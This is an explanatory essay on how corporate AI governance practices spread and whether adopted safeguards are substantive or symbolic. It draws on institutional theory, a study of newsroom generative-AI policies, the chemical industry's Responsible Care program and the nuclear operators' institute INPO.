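# How AI risk practices spread among companies through professional networks and closed forums

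## Why organizations copy one another, and how to tell a safeguard from a symbol

AI governance inside companies is the set of rules, offices, tests and outside checks a firm uses to try to keep its AI systems from doing harm. These arrangements increasingly look alike across companies. Developers of the strongest models publish safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous capabilities the developers test for and what they will do if they find them. Firms that build or use AI appoint governance officers, buy audits, seek certificates and sign joint pledges. Many of these practices spread through directors who sit on two boards, staff who change employers, consultants with many clients, and members of industry bodies that meet in private.

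Since the 1970s, sociologists have studied how practices spread among organizations and whether they change what the organizations do or mainly how they look. Most of this research has been on schools, hospitals, city governments and large corporations. Sociologists call the set of firms, regulators, suppliers, professions and critics that watch and respond to one another an organizational field. Diffusion is the spread of a practice through the field over time. Isomorphism is the process by which organizations in the field come to resemble one another. In *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, a review of four decades of research, Boxenbaum and Jonsson (2017) complain that scholars have often mistaken diffusion for isomorphism. For example, a hundred firms may each appoint an AI officer but give the post such different powers that the firms are no more alike than before.

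### Structures adopted for legitimacy

*Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) proposes that one source of formal structure is society's ideas of what a proper organization has, such as a personnel office, a research unit or a safety program. An organization that adopts these gains legitimacy, meaning that investors, courts, employees and the public accept it as sound and are slower to question its conduct. Legitimacy brings resources and improves the odds of survival, whether or not the structure helps the work. The paper calls these ideas myths because people take their effectiveness for granted. Earlier theorists had assumed that firms had departments, job titles and written procedures because these were the most effective way to coordinate complicated work, but field research repeatedly found people breaking the rules, leaving decisions unimplemented and working around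 the organization chart.

Safety was one of their examples. Once environmental safety had become an established public concern, a large organization needed formal safety rules and a safety department. It also needed No Smoking signs, whether or not it enforced them, because without them it could be accused of negligence. Economic forecasts can work the same way. Perhaps nobody in the firm reads or believes them, but they reassure investors, and managers can cite them after a failure as proof that they acted prudently.

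The argument applies more strongly to some organizations than to others. Customers and governments can inspect a car, so a carmaker's survival depends partly on the quality of its cars. Nobody can inspect a high school graduate that way, so outsiders judge a school by its certified teachers and approved curriculum. Protection against rare accidents is more like schooling than carmaking. A year without a disaster may reflect a good safety department or good luck, and a visitor who sees the department cannot tell whether it prevented a disaster.

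Structures adopted to satisfy outsiders cause problems inside an organization, because general rules fit particular jobs badly and different audiences want incompatible things. An organization can avoid these conflicts by letting its daily work diverge from its formal policy, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Managers delegate the work to professionals and do not check it closely. The organization keeps its goals vague and its data on results out of sight, as when "Hospitals treat, not cure, patients." Inspections become ceremonial, since a thorough one would expose the gap between policy and practice. Meyer and Rowan argue that accrediting agencies, boards of trustees and government offices go along with this, accepting credentials at face value because that is more comfortable than finding out. If they are right, an auditor may be as reluctant as the client to find problems, which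 is a concern for any scheme that relies on audits and certificates.

Meyer and Rowan did not consider any of this fraud. They argued that people who publicly show confidence in a structure also commit themselves to making things work in practice. A safety officer hired for show can still be conscientious. Meyer and Rowan took no position on whether decoupled organizations serve society worse in the long run.

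### Three pressures toward similarity

Six years later, in *The Iron Cage Revisited*, DiMaggio and Powell (1983) examined how organizations come to resemble one another. They argued that competition had once pushed organizations toward the same bureaucratic form, but that by the late twentieth century the pressure came mostly from the state and the professions. They found it paradoxical that managers who rationally try to change their organizations end up making them more alike. They described three processes that produce this resemblance.

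Coercive isomorphism comes from those an organization depends on. The obvious case is a government that can punish it, but Boxenbaum and Jonsson also count a customer that will buy only from suppliers with a certificate from the standards body ISO. Mimetic isomorphism comes from uncertainty. When managers understand a technology poorly or cannot say what their goals are, they model their organization on one that seems successful. Normative isomorphism comes from the professions. People with the same training carry the same idea of good practice into every firm that hires them, and they update it by meeting one another.

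In practice the three overlap. Suppose a bank asks a software supplier for its AI policy, the supplier hires a compliance lawyer to write one, and the lawyer adapts the document she wrote for her last employer. The bank applied coercion, the lawyer brought a professional norm, and the supplier ended up with a policy copied from another organization.

The theory is famous, but the evidence for it is mixed. Boxenbaum and Jonsson found that only a minority of the studies that invoke isomorphism measure whether organizations have become more similar, and those that do reach different answers. Research on American schools found more similarity at the higher administrative levels than near the classroom. In American higher education, the programs that colleges offered grew more varied as the field matured. A study of British public organizations found that most had complied with the pressure on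 them, but that they had converged much less on a common practice. Beckert (2010), in *Institutional Isomorphism Revisited*, adds that DiMaggio and Powell never claimed convergence was more important than divergence, and that the success of their article left the field with a one-sided picture. Researchers therefore need to measure similarity in each case, and the answer depends on whether they measure offices, documents or work.

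### Two ways for a practice to come loose

Meyer and Rowan described decoupling as a gap between policy and practice, in which a rule exists but people do not follow it. Westphal and Zajac studied an example in *Explaining Institutional Decoupling*. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, large American corporations were under pressure to show that they kept their managers in check, and many announced programs to buy back their own shares. Some companies then bought the shares, while others left their spending unchanged. Anyone could compare the announcements with the purchases, but few safety policies can be checked this way.

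A gap between policy and practice is not always a deception. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, studied 17 multinational corporations through 359 interviews with people inside and outside them. They found that firms under identical pressure separated policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. When local units responded without coordination across the firm, the gap was sometimes deliberate and sometimes unplanned. A gap can also close. Boxenbaum and Jonsson cite research on American employment equity law by the sociologist Lauren Edelman, who found that employers changed their formal structure first and their practice afterward. They did so even while they had a large say in what counted as compliance, an influence scholars call legal endogeneity.

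Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argued that the familiar gap between policy and practice hides a more common and more consequential gap between practice and its purpose. Demands for transparency and accountability have made it harder for organizations to ignore their own policies, so more of them now do what they promised, even if the work doesn't serve its purpose. For example, staff may complete every line of a risk checklist that omits the most important risk. Bromley and Powell called this means-ends decoupling. They expected that organizations where it is hard to see whether the means serve the end would develop more complicated internal structures, reform themselves continually, and divert resources from their core goal.

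Closing the gap between a standard's rules and what firms do may widen the gap between what firms do and what the standard is meant to achieve. Frank Wijen made this case about voluntary sustainability standards, and *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?* (Haack and Schoeneborn, 2014) was written in reply. A standard-setter that wants firms to comply in earnest writes concrete, uniform rules and attaches strong incentives to them. Those rules suit a field in which causes are simple. Where causes are tangled and local conditions vary, rigid rules prevent people on the spot from using their judgment, and the firm complies faithfully without making the forest or the workforce any better off. AI safety faces a severe form of this problem because the technology changes faster than most standards do, so precise rules go out of date sooner, even though they are easier to audit.

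### Early adopters, late adopters and the ties between them

The date a firm adopts a practice can be a clue to its reasons. The classic evidence comes from American city government. In the late nineteenth century, politicians in most cities gave municipal jobs to their supporters. Civil service rules replaced this with hiring by examination and protection against political dismissal. Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker (1983) traced the change from 1880 to 1935. Cities that adopted the rules before about 1915 tended to be larger and have a bigger middle class, and they appeared to be solving problems of their own. Later adopters seemed to be following what had become the accepted way to run a city.

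That reading depends on inferring that legitimacy drives adoption once a city's own circumstances stop predicting it, but the cause could be another circumstance that nobody measured. *Civil Service Adoption in America* (Anzia and Trounstine 2024) identifies one candidate, pressure from firefighters. In data on more than 1,000 municipal governments, cities with early firefighters' organizations were significantly more likely to adopt civil service in the first decades of the twentieth century. Firefighters wanted the job security, and where they had organized they could press for it. In Salem, Oregon, in 1932 they dropped leaflets over the whole city. Their international union dates from 1918, just after the point at which Tolbert and Zucker saw legitimacy take over. From 1939 federal law also required merit hiring for local staff who administered certain social programs, so a city that adopted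 late might have been seeking legitimacy, responding to its own employees or complying with federal law. Anzia and Trounstine concede that their data make it hard to isolate any single path, but they show that conformity cannot be the default explanation for late adoption.

Total quality management, a program for measuring and continually improving how work gets done, spread through American business in the 1980s and 1990s. *Customization or Conformity?* (Westphal, Gulati and Shortell, 1997) used survey and archival data on more than 2,700 hospitals to study how they adopted it. Early adopters tailored the program to their own needs and became more efficient. Later ones adopted the standard form and gained legitimacy instead. This may partly be a selection effect, since the hospitals with the most to gain from the program had the most reason to start early. Even so, the same label covered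 different practices depending on when a hospital adopted the program, and a count of hospitals "with a quality program" would not have shown the difference.

Westphal and colleagues also concluded that the influence of a hospital's network on the form of its program varied with these institutional pressures. Gerald Davis and Henrich Greve (1997) studied how two practices spread among large American corporations during the takeover wave of the 1980s. A poison pill makes a hostile takeover prohibitively expensive, usually by letting the other shareholders buy stock at a discount once a bidder has acquired a large stake. A golden parachute guarantees executives a generous payment if a takeover costs them their jobs. Pills spread quickly between companies that shared a director, while parachutes spread slowly among companies located near one another. Boxenbaum and Jonsson review similar findings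 on board networks and on executives who change employers. One study they cite, of a large bank's benchmarking team, found that the bank imitated highly prestigious firms and firms from which it had recruited executives.

### Newsroom rules for generative AI

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 gave thousands of organizations the same problem at once. News publishers were among those that quickly wrote rules, and *Policies in Parallel?*, by Becker, Simon and Crum, compares those rules to see how similar they were.

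The researchers began with twelve countries where at least one publisher was known to have AI guidelines by August 2023. Ten were in Western Europe, Scandinavia and North America, and the other two were Brazil and India. In each country they chose leading outlets of several types by weekly use, added some that local experts suggested, and wrote to 207 organizations. They collected 52 policies. They found 33 online, received eight from publishers, and obtained eleven by other routes, including contacts inside the newsrooms. Of the remaining organizations, seven were still drafting a policy, eleven had none, ten would not share theirs, and 127 never answered. Two coders independently classified all 52 policies, and their agreement averaged 0.94 on a standard scale where 1 is perfect.

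The policies converged on principle. Forty-seven publishers called for transparency about the use of AI and 44 for human supervision in some form. Forty-five listed permitted uses and 35 listed forbidden ones. Agreement thinned out as the subject became more practical:

| Subject | Publishers, out of 52 |
|---|---|
| Transparency about AI use | 47 |
| How to tell readers about it | 8 |
| A statement that the policy will change over time | 33 |
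| A fixed interval for updates | 2 |
| Any mechanism of enforcement or accountability | 4 |
| Dependence on technology companies | 5 |

Commercial publishers were still more likely than public ones to specify both permitted and forbidden uses of AI (30 of 39, compared with 4 of 13). This surprised the researchers, because earlier work on immersive journalism had found stricter rules at publicly funded broadcasters.

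Becker and colleagues read the overall pattern as a sign of isomorphism, and they have some direct evidence. One of them found during fieldwork that the guidelines of the BBC and the German broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk, which had circulated through trade publications and conferences, inspired other guidelines. The people who work on AI in journalism are a small community and meet through bodies such as the London School of Economics' JournalismAI initiative. Some publishers withheld their policies because they feared giving away strategy. Others withheld them because they worried about looking amateurish beside their peers, which implies that they were watching those peers.

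Still, similar texts do not prove copying, and Becker and colleagues say they cannot establish causality. Journalists in many countries already valued accuracy and independence, so editors who have never read one another's rules may all respond to a tool that invents facts by requiring a human to check its output. The measure of similarity was also lenient. The researchers counted a feature as homogeneous if more than 60 percent of policies agreed on it, although at least half will always agree on a yes-or-no item. Nearly two-thirds of the features passed. Shared omissions also counted as similarities. For example, 48 publishers were classed as alike because they had no enforcement mechanism, but short documents leave out most things. The publishers who provided or posted their rules may also have been those with the most presentable, and therefore most conventional, policies.

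One comparison does support copying as an explanation. Earlier studies of newsrooms' social media guidelines found no such uniformity, although the journalists who wrote them held the same professional values, so shared values alone seem insufficient to explain it. But the earlier samples were small, and generative AI may leave less room for disagreement than Twitter did. Becker and colleagues treat AI itself as a coercive force with similar effects everywhere. That stretches DiMaggio and Powell's term, but if it is correct, it weakens the case for imitation, because a common force can make organizations alike even if they never look at one another.

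Research outside journalism offers other rival explanations. In *The convergence of corporate social responsibility practices*, Misani (2010) considered institutional isomorphism alongside herd behavior, in which each firm follows the crowd, and strategic cooperation, in which firms agree to act together because they share a problem. He applied all three to a steel industry scheme that used shared knowledge to get poor performers to cut carbon dioxide emissions. Firms that cooperate in this way adopt uniform practices for reasons that have little to do with appearances, so uniformity alone is no reason to distrust a peer forum. Endacott and Leonardi, in *Artificial Intelligence as an Endogenous Mechanism of Institutional Isomorphism*, describe a newer way that practices become alike. An AI tool that learns from all its users steers each toward what suits the average one, as when an email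 program offers everyone the same opening line. Companies that draft their AI policies with the same few chatbots could converge this way without consulting one another.

### How a shared shock can pass for imitation

A small model shows why the shape of an adoption curve cannot settle the matter. Take a firm that has not yet adopted some practice. Its chance of adopting in the coming quarter is

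p = a + b·L + c·F + d·T

Here *a* is the chance that the firm adopts for reasons of its own. *L* is the legal pressure on the firm, from 0 to 1. *F* is the share of firms in the field that had adopted by the end of the last quarter. *T* is 1 if the firm has a tie to an adopter, such as a shared director, and 0 otherwise. The weights *b*, *c* and *d* measure how strongly firms respond to *L*, *F* and *T*.

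In this invented example, two countries have 100 firms each, and none has an AI policy at the start. Northland has no law requiring one, and its firms watch what other firms do, so *a* is 0.10, *c* is 1, and the other weights are zero. In the first quarter, each firm has a 10 percent chance of adopting a policy, and about 10 do. *F* is then 0.10, so each of the remaining 90 firms has a 20 percent chance in the second quarter, and about 18 adopt. With 28 adopters, the chance rises to 38 percent in the third quarter, and it keeps rising as more firms adopt.

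In Southland, firms ignore one another. A widely reported accident has led the government to announce a rule with a deadline, and the pressure grows as the date approaches. The weight *b* is 1, every other weight is zero, and *L* takes the values 0.10, 0.20, 0.38, 0.65 and 0.94 over five quarters.

| Quarter | Chance of adopting, both countries | New adopters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10 | 10 |
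| 2 | 20% | 18 | 28 |
| 3 | 38% | 27 | 55 |
| 4 | 65% | 29 | 84 |
| 5 | 94% | 15 | 99 |

The same table describes both countries. Adoption in each starts slowly, rises steeply and then levels off, a pattern people associate with contagion, even though no firm in Southland copied another. The cause still matters in practice. If Southland's government withdraws the rule in the second quarter, adoption stops. In Northland it would continue, and a flaw in the first ten firms' policies might spread with it.

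To separate the two, one has to look at which firms adopt and in what order. Suppose that after the first quarter, 30 of the remaining 90 firms share a director with an adopter. If directors make no difference, the 18 new adopters in the second quarter should include about 6 of those 30 firms and 12 of the other 60. If influence travels only through directors, with *a* at 0.10 and *d* at 0.30, connected firms have a 40 percent chance of adopting and the others have a 10 percent chance. That gives 12 adopters among the connected firms and 6 among the rest. The total is still 18, so the adoption curve up to that point is the same in both cases.

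Even that split can mislead, because the 30 connected firms might be the largest and have the most to lose from the coming rule, in which case they would have adopted early even without the directors. A researcher can compare connected and unconnected firms of the same size and legal exposure, or look for ties that arose for unrelated reasons, such as when a director joined years before anyone had heard of the practice. Distinctive phrases that recur across documents also help, as does testimony from the people who wrote them. Most AI practices have less evidence available, often only a handful of firms, a few publication dates and some similar wording.

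### Four questions for each case

A safeguard may protect people well or be useless, whether a company copied it or developed it in-house. Four questions make it possible to judge each case on the same terms.

**Is the practice on paper?** A published policy, a job title or a certificate is enough to show this, which is why most counts of adoption check only this. The newsroom study, for example, established what 52 organizations had written down.

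**Do people carry out the policy?** The evidence is in records of tests, budgets, staff time and inspections, preferably from someone who does not depend on the firm's goodwill. A firm that has a policy but does not do the work it requires has decoupled policy from practice.

**Does it change decisions?** Adoption is substantive when the practice changes what the firm decides or does, and symbolic when the firm has the name or form of the practice but decides as before. For example, a company can run every test it promised and still launch on the planned date whatever the results. Evidence of substantive adoption would be a delayed release, a withdrawn or redesigned product, or a reallocated budget, together with some reason to think the firm would otherwise have chosen differently.

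**Does it reduce harm?** A practice can change decisions without making anyone safer, a problem called means-ends decoupling. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) urges researchers who study corporate responsibility to shift their attention from whether companies carry out their activities to how those activities affect the environment and society. Measuring this requires data on outcomes and a fair comparison, because adopters that have fewer accidents than other firms may have been more careful before they adopted anything. Older industries have had decades to collect such data, but for most AI practices there isn't enough evidence to answer all of the earlier questions, let alone this one.

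## The chemical industry's Responsible Care program

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed at least 3,000 people and injured about 200,000, according to Gunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*. The chemical industry's main response was Responsible Care, a set of health, safety and environmental codes that companies must accept to belong to the industry's trade association. American chemical plants have to report their toxic releases and serious accidents to the government, so researchers could compare members with non-members over many years.

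Responsible Care began before the Bhopal disaster. Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop (2004), in *Responsible Care*, trace it to a one-page statement of good intentions that the Canadian Chemical Producers' Association wrote in 1979. Dow Canada's polling in the early 1980s showed that people within six kilometers of its plants had opinions about Dow, while people farther away judged Dow by the whole industry. A company in that position can run its plants safely and still have its reputation damaged by a competitor's accident. Yet when the association asked all its members to sign the statement, several balked, partly because their lawyers feared that a judge would hold them to it after an accident. After Bhopal and a poll that showed wide public distrust, the association made the commitment a condition of membership and set up task forces to write detailed codes.

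The American Chemistry Council, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, says it adopted the program in October 1988. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000), the first large study of the program's effects, gives the year as 1989.

### Free riding on a shared reputation

Suppose one firm has half of an industry's sales and fifty others have 1 percent each. Each firm's cleanup of its plants costs it $10 million and improves the industry's reputation, a benefit worth $30 million in total and shared in proportion to sales. The big firm gets $15 million from its own cleanup, so it will clean up whatever the others do. A small firm gets only $300,000 from its own, so it does better to free ride, skipping the cleanup and benefiting from the reputation that others paid for. If all fifty-one firms cleaned up, each small firm would get about $15 million in benefits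 for the $10 million it spent, but no small firm has a reason to go first.

A program that every firm can join may not solve this. King and Lenox warn that poor performers may join to hide among better ones, and that members may do less than they promised because membership protects them from criticism.

The American program had ten guiding principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices. The codes covered emergency planning and relations with neighbors, pollution prevention, process safety (preventing fires, explosions and leaks), workers' health, distribution, and product stewardship, which extends a firm's responsibility to what its suppliers and customers do with chemicals. They prescribed procedures but did not require specific results. The pollution code, for example, called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount. King and Lenox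 point out that a firm could comply by redesigning its production or by using less paper in the office.

Each year, every member company graded its own progress, and its chief executive signed the form and sent it to the association. At first, only a consultant who added up the totals knew how any one company was doing, according to Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice*. In 1996 the board began giving the names of laggards to one of its committees, and board members and staff urged those firms to do more. In 2000 it decided to rank all 191 members on parts of their performance and circulate the ranking among them. Chief executives also met quarterly in regional groups, where those from leading firms pressed the others to follow the codes, according to Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*. The forum was closed, and the public did not learn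 which members were failing.

The association's stated policy was to revoke the membership of any company that persistently ignored the program, but it had expelled no one when King and Lenox wrote. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist." Antitrust law limits how far competitors may punish one another. A trade association also depends on its members' dues, and a company that dislikes the demands can quit and still benefit from the lobbying. Some firms reportedly resigned under pressure.

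From 1994 a member company could ask for a review by a team of industry managers and outsiders. The team checked whether the company had, for example, a written plan for transport accidents, but did not judge whether the plan would work, and the company decided who saw the report. In 1992 an activist organization, the Public Interest Research Group, had telephoned 192 member facilities with nine questions about policies that the program required them to make public. Only 58 percent responded, and 17 percent of those answered every question. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that when the group tried again in 1998, a quarter of the facilities were willing and able to share the required information.

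### Members and non-members compared

King and Lenox studied 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 firms, using 1987 to 1996 data from the Toxics Release Inventory, the federal database of plants' toxic emissions. Between 130 and 160 of those firms were members at any given time, and because they were large, they owned about a third of the plants. King and Lenox weighted emissions of 246 chemicals by toxicity, since a pound of one chemical can be far more harmful than a pound of another. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally release, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that amount.

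The firms that joined were larger, better known and more dependent on chemicals, as one would expect, since such firms had the most to lose from a bad industry reputation. They also polluted more than other firms in their sector. In one set of estimates, members then improved more slowly than non-members. In another, which controlled for lasting differences between firms, the program had no detectable effect, but that estimate relied only on the few firms that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about saying the program had done harm, but more confident that it had not sped up members' improvement.

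Meanwhile, the whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half. Lenox attributed the long decline mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), so a member could truthfully report large reductions that it would have made without Responsible Care.

### How selection can reverse a comparison

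If dirtier or more dangerous firms are likelier to join, a plain comparison of members with others can give the wrong answer. In this invented industry, members and non-members have 1,000 plants each, and the program works:

| Type of plant | Members' plants | Accidents in a year | Non-members' plants | Accidents in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous processes | 800 | 32 (4%) | 200 | 10 (5%) |
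| Simple processes | 200 | 1 (0.5%) | 800 | 8 (1%) |
| All plants | 1,000 | 33 (3.3%) | 1,000 | 18 (1.8%) |

Members have a lower accident rate than non-members in both kinds of plant, but their overall rate is nearly twice as high because four-fifths of their plants do dangerous work. At non-members' rates for each kind of plant, members' plants would have had 42 accidents, so the program prevented nine. Someone who read only the bottom row would wrongly conclude that it caused fifteen. A program can also look more effective than it is if the firms that join were already the most careful.

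Researchers have difficulty comparing equally hazardous plants because databases omit much of what makes a plant dangerous or dirty. One remedy is an instrumental variable, a factor that makes a firm more likely to join the program but has no effect of its own on the outcome. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, used the characteristics of a firm's other plants. Suppose local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining the program now costs Dow less, since it has to do some of the work anyway. If Dow joins as a result, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member's plant for reasons unrelated to Louisiana.

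With this correction, they estimated from data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent over that of an equivalent non-member's plant. Pollution in the sample was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the increase was equal to nearly four years of decline.

The method assumes that a company does not transfer cleaner technology between its plants, which is a strong assumption for a firm like Dow, although the researchers ran statistical checks on it. The estimate also differs from the results in an earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, which covered fewer plants. That draft found no reduction on average, and increases of 7 to 9 percent in air pollution per employee in only a few versions of the model. The finding that members did not cut pollution faster is much better supported than any estimate of how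 far they fell behind.

### Why accidents could fall when pollution did not

The same two researchers also matched plants to federal records of accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in the hospital. Members' plants had 1.59 accidents per 100 plants a year and the others had 1.12, a pattern similar to the bottom row of the table. But after correcting for selection, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, found that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69.3 percent.

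That figure probably overstates the benefit. The researchers report it as statistically significant only at the 10 percent level, which is looser than the usual 5 percent. It also implies that without the program, members' plants would have had 4.31 accidents per 100, nearly four times the rate at non-members' plants. When the researchers paired members' plants with similar non-members' plants, the estimated benefit fell to 0.66 fewer accidents per 100 plants a year. Pairing cannot correct for unrecorded differences between the plants, so the size of the benefit remains uncertain. But both estimates show a reduction, and the program probably did prevent some accidents in its first decade.

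Finger and Gamper-Rabindran explain the contrast between accidents and pollution by who bears the costs and who benefits. An explosion wrecks the company's plant, injures its workers and raises its insurance and liability costs. Prevention is largely a matter of management attention, which costs little, and workers have a strong reason to cooperate because their lives are at risk. Toxic releases mostly harm people outside the plant. Several chemicals in the inventory were unregulated, so a company gained little by cutting them, and doing so required redesigning production or buying treatment equipment. A company that promised to reduce both accidents and pollution would thus keep its promise on accidents, because preventing them paid for itself. Accidents are also hard to hide, and Gunningham had observed that the public quickly connects a chemical disaster with the company that owns the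 plant.

This explains why members did no better than others on pollution, but not why they did worse. King and Lenox's idea that membership protects a firm from criticism might explain that, and some evidence suggests the program protected the industry's reputation. Before the program began, an accident at one chemical company lowered the share prices of others with related operations. Those losses were much smaller after it began, according to research by Michael Barnett and Andrew King (2008) that the Tuck School of Business describes in *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business*. Investors may have been responding to the program's name, or to a real drop in the risk of accidents.

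### Compulsory certification

In 2002 the American association decided to require outside certification. Debra Phillips, who ran the program, gave the reasons in *Quality Digest*. She wrote that 87 percent of the program had gone beyond legal requirements in 1988, but only 25 percent still did by 2002 because regulation had caught up. Performance had leveled off in some areas, and outsiders were calling for independent oversight. Customers were also applying pressure. In 1999 Ford and General Motors had told their direct suppliers to get certified to ISO 14001, the international standard for environmental management systems. King and Lenox had meanwhile argued that self-regulation needs informed outsiders to administer penalties, as the government regulator did for the nuclear operators' institute. King writes in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, an essay for the Tuck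 School, that the industry resisted their study at first and then acted on it.

Many members objected because they did not want to pay for another audit in a downturn, and some feared that the program would become about paperwork instead of ethics. Others argued that nobody had shown that management systems improve performance. The majority went ahead anyway, and from 2005 members had to obtain certificates from outside auditors. The first certificates were due by the end of 2007, with renewal every three years. Members could use the association's own management-system standard or a version that added its requirements to ISO 14001.

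Two studies lend support to the last group of objectors. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, compared members with non-members before and after the rule changed, and found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, made the same comparison for accidents at 1,136 plants and found no significant effect. The accident result is weaker because, at the earlier rate of one or two accidents per 100 plants a year, the study's 10,315 yearly observations would contain fewer than 200 accidents, and a modest improvement could easily go undetected.

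In their 2014 draft, Li and colleagues also looked for the reduction in accidents that Finger and Gamper-Rabindran had found, but could not detect it among members between 1995 and 2010. They suggested that the benefit was limited to the early years, or that non-members had caught up.

Certification could hardly have fixed the weakness that King and Lenox saw in the original codes. An auditor who certifies a management system confirms that the firm has procedures and follows them, but the firm still chooses how much pollution to cut. Even if perfect audits made every firm follow its procedures, those practices could still fall short of their purpose.

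The American Chemistry Council continues to report improvements. Its *Responsible Care Safety By The Numbers* (2026) reports more than 2,000 outside audits since 2004 and a 24 percent fall since 2017 in the most serious class of leaks, fires and similar events. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports a 6 percent fall in hazardous air pollutants. Neither set of figures includes a comparison with non-members, so they have the same problem as members' reports in the 1990s.

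### Did peer pressure change company culture?

Defenders of the program think emissions are too narrow a test. Rees (1997), in *Development of Communitarian Regulation in the Chemical Industry*, treated it as a community of firms that regulates itself, and he and Gunningham argued in an article the same year that an industry can develop its own morality. On this view, a chief executive who has to explain a poor record to peers feels ashamed of it, and managers who work with the codes for years come to see neighbors and customers as part of their job. Gunningham thought the large companies had a strong motive to take the program seriously because they had concluded that advertising would not get them out of trouble. But he also expected the scheme to need government and third-party oversight, because small firms had less to lose and markets reward short-term profit.

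The best evidence in the program's defense comes from *Industry codes as agents of change* (Howard, Nash and Ehrenfeld, 1999), which reports interviews at 16 mid-sized companies. Nash sorts the companies into four groups. "Drifters" mostly wrote down what they already did, and "promoters" used the program to advertise it. "Adopters" brought in designers and product managers, while "leaders" put substantial money and senior managers' time into the program. Virtually all the companies had involved employees more in community relations. All 16 said they had begun to audit the safety of their chemical carriers, and a handful had dropped distributors that fell short.

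These changes also reached chemical distributors. Tired of a different audit from every supplier, they set up their own program in 1991 and made outside verification compulsory years before the manufacturers did. Their association expelled three firms in 1995 for refusing to take part, and later expelled nine more for refusing on-site audits. This was substantive adoption, though the pressure came from suppliers who could take their business elsewhere, and shame may have played little part.

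There is less evidence that Responsible Care changed the culture inside the plants. A study of three Canadian companies, cited by Moffet and colleagues, found that they made decisions more slowly and carefully, changed pay schemes that had conflicted with the program, and gave up sales to customers who did not meet its standards. The study used interviews, so its findings depend on what the companies said about themselves. A 1995 survey by the American association found that 35 percent of the industry's employees did not know what Responsible Care was, seven years after it began. That same year Tioxide, then a member in Canada, received the largest penalty ever imposed under Canadian federal environmental law.

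The accident results fit the cultural account, since chief executives who answer to one another might well pay more attention to safety, but they fit the cost-based account equally well. The two accounts differ on pollution, because only a company whose values had changed would sometimes spend money for its neighbors' benefit. The plant data on pollution from the 1990s favor the cost-based account.

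## The nuclear operators' institute and its confidential ratings

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year, the companies that ran America's nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. Like the chief executives' meetings in Responsible Care, INPO is a closed forum in which stronger firms press weaker ones. But INPO also sends its own teams into the plants and grades them, and it once helped remove a member's top executives.

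One of INPO's founders later told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, that in April and May 1979 many in the industry saw the need for such a body. That October, the presidential commission investigating the Three Mile Island accident recommended that the industry "set and police its own standards of excellence."

The political scientist Joseph Rees examined the utilities' motives in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), drawing on more than 100 interviews. According to Rees, industry leaders came to believe that a disaster at any one plant would threaten every company that owned a nuclear plant, because the utilities, like the chemical companies, shared a reputation.

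Shared danger can also lead companies to hide problems. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, describes how the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer. When damaging facts about both companies began to emerge, other plant owners pressed them to settle, and they did.

### How INPO inspects and grades a plant

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill studied the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 2011 as a possible model for offshore drilling. At the time, INPO covered 104 reactors at 66 sites, run by 26 utilities, and visited each site every two years.

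An inspection team has about 20 people. A third are permanent INPO staff, a third are on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest work for other utilities and join for that one inspection. The team spends two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site and another week or two writing its report. On site, it watches operators handle simulated emergencies and looks at maintenance, engineering, training and how the plant corrects its own mistakes. INPO avoids checklists because it doesn't want plants to do only enough to satisfy a list. After the report, the plant must say in writing how it will fix each problem, and the next team checks whether it did.

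The visiting inspectors also spread practices. According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), utilities lent the institute more than 600 people for short assignments in 2006, and these people took home ideas from the plants they visited. This is how professionals make organizations more alike, as DiMaggio and Powell described, but here the inspectors see the work as well as the documents.

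INPO grades each site from 1, the best, to 5, which triggers a shutdown. At the time of the oil-spill commission's report, about 40 percent of sites had a 1, 40 to 50 percent had a 2, and 10 to 15 percent had a 3 or 4. INPO had not given a 5 since the late 1980s. Once a year, INPO's president gathers the utilities' chief executives in a private room and shows them every site's grade. A chief executive whose site gets a 4 has to explain it to the others at the meeting. At dinner that evening, INPO congratulates the owners of the top-rated plants in front of a larger audience and doesn't mention the other plants.

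The grades can't show whether the industry is improving. INPO reports that the number of plants graded 1 or 2 stayed fairly constant while its standards rose, so a plant had to improve to keep its grade.

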